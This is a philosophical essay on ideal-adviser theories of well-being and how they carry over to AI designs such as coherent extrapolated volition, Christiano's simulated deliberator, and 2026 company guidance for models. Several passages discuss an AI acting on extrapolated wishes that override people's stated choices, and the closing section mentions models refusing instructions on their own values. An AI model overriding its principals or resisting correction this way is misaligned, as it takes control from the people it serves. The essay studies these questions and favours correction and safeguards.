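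Suppose a woman keeps bees, reads slowly, sees her sister on Sundays, and is content. An adviser that can read a library in a second and feel emotions she has no words for may find her week unbearably dull, though nothing in it is bad for her.

In *Against utilitarianism*, the blogger gwern calls it an obvious anthropomorphism to think that such a judge would despise people and wish them dead. That would be a fair reply for a judge designed from scratch, but Railton's adviser is supposed to be a version of this woman. If a theorist removes the adviser's human reactions to prevent contempt, it becomes less clear why the adviser should speak for her.

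Railton's wording offers a better defense. The adviser has to consider being in the original person's place, with her tastes and abilities. Someone who had never read faster wouldn't miss it, so an adviser that imagined her life accurately would also imagine her contentment. Railton's measurement problem still remains. A concert pianist who tries to imagine having been born without an ear for music may be unable to stop grieving for the music.

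Another reply is the Arbital commenter's limit, under which the adviser may know only what the original could learn with enough time and resources. Carlsmith describes roughly this kind of adviser, a ghostly version of himself that has endless patience and can travel anywhere in space and time. The ghost can't understand anything that Carlsmith couldn't understand with his own brain, and it can't redesign its own mind. He says these limits make him trust it more.

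The limit makes Sobel's verdict less likely but doesn't rule it out. A ghost that had spent ten thousand years exploring the wonders of the universe might still find Sundays with her sister dull. The limit also provides the least help to people who have the most difficulty learning. A man with a severe intellectual disability would get an adviser who knew only a little more than he did, when he might need a better-informed one to avoid serious harm.

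### Advice the original could accept

Shemmer argues that Railton left out the standards an adviser should use. If John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, he wants this for his own sake, so his wish doesn't show what is good for the neighbor. Similarly, an adviser that wanted leisure for itself and hard work for the original might just enjoy watching the original suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent doesn't solve this, because benevolence means trying to promote someone's well-being, which the theory is supposed to define.

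Shemmer instead asks what the adviser could reasonably want for someone while respecting that person's autonomy. He considers a man who thinks his glass of bitter lemonade is gin. If the adviser wants him to stop wanting the drink, it is hoping for a sudden change of mind that makes no sense given what he knows. If the adviser imagines him with all its information, he becomes identical to the adviser, and Railton's distinction between them disappears. So Shemmer has the adviser suppose that the man learns of its advice. The adviser may then recommend only desires it could justify to him, or at least to someone he has good reason to trust.

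The man with the glass of petrol gets the right advice under this restriction, because someone could test the liquid and he already wants to stay alive. Galaxy Joe can't recommend his mirrors, because he has no justification that the original Joe, or anyone Joe has reason to trust, could follow.

The restriction is much harder to accept when the relevant truth is an experience. Shemmer imagines being in the mood for an action film and wanting to see the latest Bond movie. It is a good action film, but watching it would make him long for something subtler and wish he had seen a drama. His adviser knows this because it has seen the film. But Shemmer has no false belief for the adviser to correct, and he thinks it can't justify its advice by describing an experience that nobody else can check. Under the restriction, the adviser therefore can't recommend the drama, although most people would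 say the drama would have been better for him. Shemmer concludes that people must give up either the theory or their intuitions about such cases.

Shemmer is probably too strict about the film. People often take a friend's word that they will hate something, because the friend has been right before. An adviser with a long record of correct predictions could justify its advice in the same way to a man who wanted to enjoy his evening. Shemmer would object that this relies on pleasure, a notion that desire theories are meant to explain. But wanting to enjoy a film is an ordinary desire, which the man can have without any theory of pleasure.

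An adviser's good record is less useful when the advice concerns what someone finds worthwhile. Shemmer describes a man who hates gay people, and whose idealized self spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man. That self now respects gay people, wants to move to San Francisco, and thinks prejudice is keeping the original from being happy. Most readers will agree, but the original will conclude that isolation has made his adviser insane. No description of the adviser's experience will persuade him otherwise, so the restriction blocks the advice.

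Shemmer also reverses the case. A gay man's adviser has a heterosexual relationship, comes to feel disgust at homosexuality, and urges him to start changing his desires. The adviser claims that its new delight feels just like one the man has known and would love to repeat. He can't check this, so the restriction protects him from the advice for the same reason it protects the bigot. An idealizing subjectivist can't treat the two cases differently just by saying that only one adviser has seen the truth.

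### Rejecting one's idealized self

The original may also fully understand the adviser and still reject its advice. Carlsmith had a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the murderous wizard in the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the friend was assuming that he would have to accept such a self's values. In Carlsmith's view, the friend could reject that self, along with the parts of him that had produced it, even if every procedure he considered ideal led to the same result. If he would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he has to decide what to do about it.

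This fits the way people react to Noggle's neo-Nazi, and it deals with Rosati's fear of repugnant traits. But it creates a serious problem for idealizing subjectivists. On their theory, if the friend's idealized self values cruelty for its own sake, then cruelty is valuable for the friend, and he is mistaken to reject it. If he isn't mistaken, the theory is false as it stands. Carlsmith largely accepts this. He still holds that people can be wrong about how to get what they already value, and that they can choose how far to trust various hypothetical versions of themselves, but he gives up the hope that any of those versions provides an authoritative standard.

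Everyone also has the freedom to refuse. The man who hates gay people finds his tolerant self as repugnant as Carlsmith's friend finds Voldemort. A theorist might say that only the friend's revulsion is well founded, and might well find false beliefs behind the bigot's. But Shemmer stipulates that the man's hatred isn't only a matter of belief, so correcting his beliefs might not remove all of it. The theorist could then claim that the man would feel differently if he were better informed and more sympathetic, but this appeals again to the idealized self he has rejected.

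## Designs for AI that act on extrapolated wishes

Carlsmith's friend could reject his idealized self because it was only imaginary. If a powerful AI had already carried out that self's wishes, his refusal would have come too late. The designers of such an AI would also need a more exact rule about which changes are allowed than philosophers usually give. They couldn't write "fully informed" and leave the details for later, because the program has to make a particular set of changes to its model of a person.

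### Fred and the diamond

In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him. A helper could get him the diamond by telling him it is in box B, opening both boxes, handing him box B, or secretly moving the diamond to box A, but only some of these leave the choice to him. The helper could also let him open the empty box, so that he takes more care next time.

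An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would build a model of Fred's mind, change the model rather than Fred himself, and predict what the changed Fred would want. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the "dynamic". He warns that calling a procedure a dynamic doesn't guarantee a sensible result, since a programmer could write one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the movement of its leaves.

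### What the four clauses permit

Coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want after four changes, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky states the changes in what he calls poetic terms, but each one permits a certain kind of alteration to the model of a person.

The "knew more" permission lets the AI correct Fred's belief about the boxes. It is the least controversial permission, though it doesn't always produce a clear answer. Fred might refuse to consider that the diamond could be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but still be indignant when he finds box A empty.

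"Thought faster" covers a larger mind as well as extra time, but Yudkowsky limits it to straightforward extensions of the thinking a person already does. He sets no maximum on these extensions, so he uses a separate measure, distance, to reduce the AI's trust in the wishes of a much larger mind.

"Were more the people we wished we were" lets the AI change emotions and desires. Yudkowsky explains it with Fred's hatred of Steve. In one version, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong, and Yudkowsky says that killing Steve wouldn't be helping Fred. In a harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that he wants to protect other people. Yudkowsky imagines looking inside Fred's mind and finding four things:

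- Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody.
- This hope would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that such beings are a myth.
- He wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and his talk of protecting others is a rationalization.
- With less hatred, he would give up the plan and be horrified by his earlier self.

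Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The last finding would prove little without the others, since a Fred with less compassion might be equally horrified by his old scruples. The first two matter more because they show that Fred wants to be free of hatred and would still want this after learning more. The father who has hated his daughter's killer for twenty years doesn't want to be free of his hatred, so this clause wouldn't let the AI remove it.

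Yudkowsky objects to letting a programmer skip this investigation and extrapolate everyone's compassion but not their hatred. He argues that the programmer's preference for compassion also came from a human mind, and that the AI will find it in other people's wishes to be better people if they share it. A programmer who builds in the preference when other people don't share it is choosing for them.

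The phrase "had grown up farther together" lets people influence one another in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell, because people normally develop in company and he hopes that social life encourages kindness. This is probably the broadest of the four permissions, since fifty years of simulated company could include cult leaders and fiery orators as well as good teachers. Yudkowsky notes that people's extrapolated wishes might exclude some influences, such as a search for the most appealing trash television. The AI would need a way to tell learning from tampering to exclude the right influences.

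Two more phrases are about the procedure itself. A desire counts only if the person would want it to count, so the AI has to check whether Fred wants his hatred included before working out what he wants. The AI may also replace the whole procedure if people would prefer a different one, according to their extrapolated wishes.

The AI combines these wishes by considering how strong and clear they are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Where people's wishes conflict, or depend on decisions they haven't made yet, he wants the AI to leave the options open.

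### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how much an AI should trust an extrapolated wish. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

*Spread* is unpredictability in a person's volition. If someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nobody can predict it any better, their volition about bananas is spread out. Making people more like their ideals can increase or reduce spread. It can increase when a man can't decide what kind of person to be, since thousands of his later choices may depend on the answer. But someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer, which would reduce the spread.

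*Muddle* is inconsistency. Someone is muddled about bananas if they wouldn't want a banana once they had it but would complain if they didn't get one. Bykvist's person who will regret their choice whether they marry or stay single is muddled in the same way.

*Distance*, or how hard a wish would be to explain to the original person, also reflects how firm the steps of the extrapolation were.

| Distance | How the person would respond | Example |
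|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | They have already made this decision | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | They would readily agree after an explanation | Fred wants box B |
| Medium | They would need a long education, and would then find it obvious | Fred doesn't want to kill Steve |
| Long | They would find it incomprehensible | Galaxy Joe wants his mirrors |

If spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the problem alone rather than guess. It should call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down safely.

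Distance is a useful warning, but it measures how hard a wish is to explain, not whether the wish is good. The altruist who reads the egoist novel needs a long education before she accepts egoism, and afterward it seems obvious to her. This puts her new values at a medium distance, like Fred's decision to spare Steve. Distance also depends on what people are used to. Yudkowsky thinks that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would treat Fred's regret after losing his hatred as a matter of short distance, like his regret about the wrong box.

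### Why distant selves may forbid more than they may command

Yudkowsky's main safeguard is that people's distant future selves can stop something fairly easily but need much stronger agreement to make something happen. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that these selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

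He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how the rule could work. Suppose the AI acts only when the weighted agreement among extrapolated people reaches 50 percent. Each grade of distance (short, medium, long) multiplies the weight by 0.8 for a command and by 0.95 for a veto. A command at long distance then needs about 98 percent of people to agree (0.5/0.8<sup>3</sup>).

| | Short distance | Medium distance | Long distance |
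|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement needed for a command | 63% | 78% | 98% |
| Agreement needed for a veto | 53% | 55% | 58% |

With these numbers, if 80 percent of people's distant selves agreed about cheesecake, they could protect it but couldn't make anyone eat it.

Letting distant selves veto actions but not command them makes sense when nobody can tell whether those selves have discovered something or merely drifted. If they have drifted, a mistaken veto usually takes away one option, while a mistaken command could reshape people's whole lives. Under this rule, Galaxy Joe couldn't make the ordinary Joe build his mirrors, though he might be able to stop Joe from destroying the materials.

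People can describe many commands as vetoes. "Make everyone study music" and "let nobody grow up without music" require the same thing. Yudkowsky partly avoids this problem by considering how many possible futures an action leaves open. His proposal requires little agreement to rule out a small set of futures but a lot to steer everyone into a small set, as compulsory music lessons would, however the rule is worded. Even a real veto can do great harm. If distant selves had strange objections to anesthetics, their veto would leave patients in pain.

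Yudkowsky lost confidence in these rules within two days of writing them. He worried that requiring broad compromise would make the programmers' early mistakes hard to undo, and decided that the whole procedure should be open to rewriting if agreement was strong enough. He thought the rules belonged mainly to a later society living under the AI's protection, and might or might not appear in the starting program. That makes the program easier to repair, but it weakens the safeguard at the stage when an error could matter most.

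### The Last Judge and the shock of the unfamiliar

Another safeguard is the Last Judge, who may only approve or reject the predicted result. Yudkowsky limits the judge to this one bit of information because a judge who could correct details would be choosing humanity's future. He would also let the programmers try perhaps three definitions of what humanity wants. Choosing among three gives them log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thinks anyone who needed that many attempts should rethink the whole approach.

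The judge may reject a good future just because it is unfamiliar. Yudkowsky thinks any much better future is certain to contain something that would horrify people today, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such an AI, look at the future it predicts, and are dismayed that nobody dies gloriously in battle. If they override the result, they impose their own values on everyone who comes after them, but if they refuse to look, an error in their program might turn the world into paperclips.

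The judge therefore needs to know which kinds of horror to trust. Yudkowsky imagines a judge who sees parents weeping over infants that an AI has turned into super-infants, along with wise philosophical justifications for the change. He doesn't expect this to happen, but admits that he wouldn't answer ten such questions correctly. A judge could reasonably start with how the people in the predicted future feel about it. The Greek's descendants don't miss the battles, whereas these parents do miss their children. But a lack of complaints proves little. Elsa didn't complain about the jazz cult, and people whose minds an AI had altered badly enough wouldn't complain either.

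Looking at a simulated future can be dangerous, since it might contain something like Carlsmith's pattern of pixels. Arbital suggests putting one volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the volunteer's answer is no. The programmers would then learn only that the result was unacceptable.

Arbital also describes a check without a human judge. The AI first extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth, then those of the people who contributed to the project. The extrapolated contributors can accept or reject the first result, but not amend it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would act without concern for others if it had unchecked power. The extrapolated contributors vote again, and if they reject this result too, the AI shuts down.

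This fallback is a drastic edit, and the people it affects may never have wanted it. Arbital defends it as a kind of poetic justice, because someone who thinks it is fine to act against others unilaterally can't fairly complain when others leave that part of him out. This is a reasonable answer to his complaint, but it doesn't show that what remains is an improved version of him. A subjectivist who wants to know what is good for *him* would need to show that.

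### The later version

Arbital's account of the proposal names three directions of change: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and better knowledge of oneself. It marks idealized wanting with an asterisk. For example, a person may want orange juice but want* lemonade, because the refrigerator has no orange juice.

Self-knowledge largely replaces the 2004 clause about becoming the people we wish we were. Arbital describes a man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of kindness. If he could read a printout of all his emotions, he would see how bitter he is toward people who wear green shoes and change his mind. Here the AI only informs him, and any change comes from his own reaction. If he read the printout and was content with his bitterness, this step would not remove it. This permission is therefore narrower and easier to defend than permission to edit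 his mind directly.

Arbital also allows some increase in self-control, which is closer to editing, and acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Watson asked Frankfurt the same question. If a man believes that his sexual desires come from the devil, an AI that strengthened his self-control would be siding with that belief against those desires.

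The list leaves out growing up together, which avoids the risk of simulated cults but also means a person has no friends who might talk them out of a bad idea.

Arbital is more cautious about when to use the proposal. It recommends that the first very capable AI carry out limited tasks, and suggests that people might agree in advance to try extrapolated volition with a second one. An AI acting on extrapolated wishes would have an open-ended mission, and even "know more" is hard to define for a machine.

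Arbital explains why people with different values might agree to the proposal by comparing them to two physicists. One thinks an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10<sup>−28</sup> grams and the other thinks it is a million times smaller. Neither would accept the other's figure or a compromise between them, but both could accept an experiment. The comparison makes the proposal look somewhat better than it is, because an electron has a mass whatever the physicists do. Two people's extrapolated wishes may differ, as Arbital concedes, and may also depend on how the AI extrapolates them. Still, people who don't yet know the results have less reason to fight over the method.

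### How the objections to ideal advisers carry over

Muehlhauser and crazy88 argue that an AI may have to work out what each individual would want before it can work out what humanity would want. The individual step closely resembles ideal adviser theories in moral philosophy, so Sobel's objections to those theories apply to it. They propose a parliament of simulated versions of the person, which answers every objection except that the members might still think the original person would be better off dead. This objection is more worrying for an AI than for a theory of well-being, because the AI might act on the parliament's judgment.

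Muehlhauser and crazy88 accept that their method will sometimes make mistakes. That is reasonable if the mistakes stay small and people can correct them later. It is less reassuring if the AI uses the method only once, to decide what kind of superintelligence to create, because the superintelligence then inherits any mistake.

A commenter on their post uses chess to explain why the designer needs an exact definition of the goal. A chess programmer can use an exact definition of a winning position, even if no computer can search every line of play. The programmer can't use a philosophy student's advice that the program should make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed ones. For human wishes, the commenter suggests modeling how a man makes decisions, separating what he values from what he believes, and rerunning the decision with the AI's knowledge. A man about to drink bleach because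 he thinks it is water would then get water.

The method works in the bleach case because the man's mistake is a belief separate from his values. It works less well for someone whose beliefs and values are mixed, such as the woman who recoils from divorce because she learned as a child that it is wicked. The commenter accepts that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and that extracting a consistent set of goals from it is not simple.

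Muehlhauser and crazy88 add that designers might have moral obligations to very accurate simulations of people. Yudkowsky would like the AI to predict people without creating conscious copies of them, but he worries that this limit could bias its predictions. In particular, the AI might be unable to work out what people would conclude about which simulations are conscious.

### Christiano's simulated deliberator

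Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a design that starts with far fewer changes. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, took the term "indirect normativity" from Bostrom. It means giving an AI its values by describing a process that would arrive at them, instead of listing the values. The shorter *Formalizing value extrapolation* (Christiano 2012) summarizes the idea, which works roughly as follows:

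1. Researchers produce an exact mathematical description of one person's brain.
2. They also describe an imaginary environment in which this person can use a computer with unlimited power.
3. The simulated person thinks for as long as they like and finally specifies a score between 0 and 1 for how well things go.
4. The real AI tries to make that score as high as possible.

The AI can reason about what the person would probably decide without having to run the simulation, much as people can be confident that a careful judge would condemn torture without holding a trial. Christiano hoped this would leave the difficult philosophy to someone with plenty of time, while people in the real world concentrated on avoiding disaster.

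Yudkowsky's four clauses tell the AI which changes to make. In Christiano's design, the person starts out unaltered and decides what to change. They might first build themselves a pleasant home, then create a community of other simulated people to work with, and only later consider enlarging their own mind. This gives people some reason to trust the first steps, since they know what an ordinary person is like. How far the deliberation goes depends on that person's character, since a very cautious person might never become able to understand what galaxy Joe understands, and a reckless one might look at the whirling pixels right away.

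One reader objected that Christiano, if shut in a box for life to answer a moral question, might become mentally ill after the first ten years or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power could make life comfortable and find company, but he accepted that their values might change in other ways. For example, they might start to care more about hypothetical people after discovering that they were hypothetical themselves. Another reader pointed out that a person who creates an attractive companion on the first day may soon prefer pleasure to finishing the job. A third suggested that if people's values are partly selfish, the simulated people would tell the AI to look after them instead of the living.

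The AI might also not understand the definition well enough at first. Christiano argued that an AI able to reason as well as people would realize that the simulated person would probably object to torture. A reader replied that being able to write down a definition doesn't mean anyone can work out what follows from it. If the researchers had scrambled the brain data with a code the AI couldn't break, the definition would still be exact, but the AI couldn't learn from it that torture was bad.

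The LessWrong post *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* makes a different complaint, that Christiano's design leaves all the details of extrapolation to the simulated people. The post recommends finding the procedure humans use to make decisions, idealizing it by its own criteria, and giving an AI the result. The complaint is fair, but the alternative leaves out much the same details, because most people's criteria for improving their own minds are incomplete and someone would have to fill the gaps.

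Christiano said that the design wasn't adequate and that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. He claimed only that it was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions wouldn't obviously lead to disaster.

Christiano later preferred a version that stays closer to real life, in which people hand decisions on to slightly later people who live under the AI's protection in a world it would bring about. These people mostly say what they want for their own future. Christiano chose people like these because very alien people would be hard for an AI to predict and might behave strangely. One difficulty he saw is that people late in the chain who notice an early mistake may keep quiet about it, because correcting it would mean choosing a future in which they never exist.

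### A ghost with an ordinary mind

Carlsmith's ghost, the version of himself that can go anywhere but can't redesign its own mind, involves even less change. It can rewind history, alter one detail, and watch what happens, such as how a stranger's childhood would have gone with a different teacher. But it works alone, and it hasn't considered every argument or proved every theorem.

Limiting the ghost to an ordinary mind lets Carlsmith roughly imagine how it would reach its conclusions, and lets the ghost explain them to him. But the ghost can then discover only what a human brain can grasp. If some of the most valuable things are beyond human understanding, the ghost will miss them.

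Carlsmith expects even this ghost to become less interested in what happens to Joe, and in whether people admire him, as it watches billions of other lives. One reader didn't see why his own idealized self should lose interest in status. Someone who cares about their standing among their colleagues could object to the ghost for the same reason, even though nobody edited its desires. Its desires changed because of what it saw, and the person may or may not think of that as learning.

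Carlsmith then gives the ghost more freedom. It may copy itself, use any technology, invite other people into its realm, and experiment with its own mind while many copies watch for signs of trouble. It could eventually found a civilization. Carlsmith would defer to the early ghosts on many things, but he begins to lose confidence in them as they become harder to understand, and eventually he can't tell whether they have gone wrong. He therefore treats them as advisers he can stop listening to, and doesn't define his values by their final report.

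Christiano sees practical value in this kind of gradual process, in which the reasoners at each small step endorse the next. People who are busy preventing catastrophes are poorly placed to think about what is good, and could sensibly defer to versions of themselves who are safe and have time. But he expects the easy gains to run out quickly. Once the reasoners are rested, safe and well informed, they face the hard question of which further changes count as improvements.

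### A long reflection by living people

A design could also leave out the hypothetical people. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describe a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future to aim for. Ord thinks people could do other things before they finished, but would need to be confident about the broad direction before taking a step they couldn't reverse.

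This has an advantage over every simulated design because the people who deliberate will also live with the result, and they can complain. A woman who thinks the debate has gone wrong can publish an article, join a protest, or persuade her neighbors. A simulated version of her can object only if the AI has modeled her well enough to predict the objection.

The long reflection can consider far less, though, because nobody in it can compare ten thousand lives or follow galaxy Joe's reasoning. It is also slow, and much of the harm from waiting would fall on people who are ill or poor now. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that only a very powerful world government could make everyone hold back from irreversible steps for so long. MacAskill himself thinks a full long reflection is unlikely and treats it as an ideal to approximate.

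It also needs a permission rule, because over two centuries schools, advertising, propaganda and conversations with AI systems would all shape what people value. Everyone who began the process would be dead, and their great-grandchildren would approve of their own values whichever of these influences had produced them. Living people can at least notice some of these influences and argue about them as they happen.

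In later work from Forethought, a research organization that MacAskill co-founded, he and Fin Moorhouse are less hopeful that reflection will lead people to agree. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that most people are unlikely to settle on the right moral views and also act on them. People may choose not to reflect much, and if there is no moral truth, their conclusions may depend on where they started and how they reflected. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargains between groups with different values.

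Bargaining makes the permission rule less important, because people can keep different values and still agree on a future. But threats can ruin the bargain. Arbital describes a procedure in which a lottery makes one person dictator if the parties can't agree. Suppose 1 percent of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else. If the others value the best future at 1 and the hell at −100, they can expect at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from the lottery. They would do better to give the 1 percent everything, even if the resulting future were worth 0 to them. An AI that extrapolated everyone's wishes perfectly could therefore still give most people a terrible deal when it combined them.

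### What laboratories tell their models in 2026

The guidance that AI companies publish for their current models stays much closer to people's stated wishes. Yudkowsky would probably approve of this for everyday help. He thinks a friend should not act on a person's extrapolated wishes beyond the point where the person would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and like to interfere in each other's lives. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to them. Yudkowsky makes an exception for a genie that could grant a fatal wish.

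Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behavior the company wants its AI model Claude to have. Rozenshtein's *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026) describes the constitution's hierarchy, with Anthropic at the top, then the businesses that build products with Claude, then the users. Claude is supposed to consider the aims behind a request as well as its wording, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Anthropic also applies a modest kind of idealization by accepting reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but a person who has said they want to improve their programming might prefer a lesson.

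In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says it cares more about how Claude behaves in particular situations than about its ethical theorizing. The company doesn't base Claude's ethics on a finished theory of idealized values. It hopes that Claude, like a decent person, can act well without first solving the philosophical problems. It also gives safety priority over Claude's own ethical judgment, mainly because its attempt to give Claude good values might fail.

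OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions, because instructions don't cover every situation. The new version is based on faithfulness to human intent and treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone wants. Under the new version, models should also strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

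Both companies mostly use a person's considered values to interpret instructions rather than overrule them. In Yudkowsky's terms, they keep their models between ground zero and a short distance. Their models would give Fred box B, or at least tell him about it, but would not simulate fifty years of thought to decide what he should want.

It can be hard to identify a person's considered wish even when his instructions are clear. Suppose a man tells his AI assistant on Monday not to let him buy any more guitars, then at one in the morning on Saturday orders it to buy one. The assistant has to treat one of these instructions as his considered wish, but a long memory of his conversations may show only that he has often felt both ways. People who favor cool judgment would choose Monday's instruction, but he might be a musician who trusts himself most late at night.

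Some critics think that Anthropic already relies too much on values. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution*, one calls the company wildly optimistic about teaching an AI human values well enough for it to act on them. When a model trained only to follow instructions refuses, that is a clear warning that something has gone wrong, but when a model trained to have complicated values of its own refuses, the training may have failed or it may have worked. The ordinary Joe has the same difficulty when he listens to galaxy Joe. Giving safety priority is a sensible partial answer, because a model that accepts correction even when it disagrees gives people time to find out whether its training failed.
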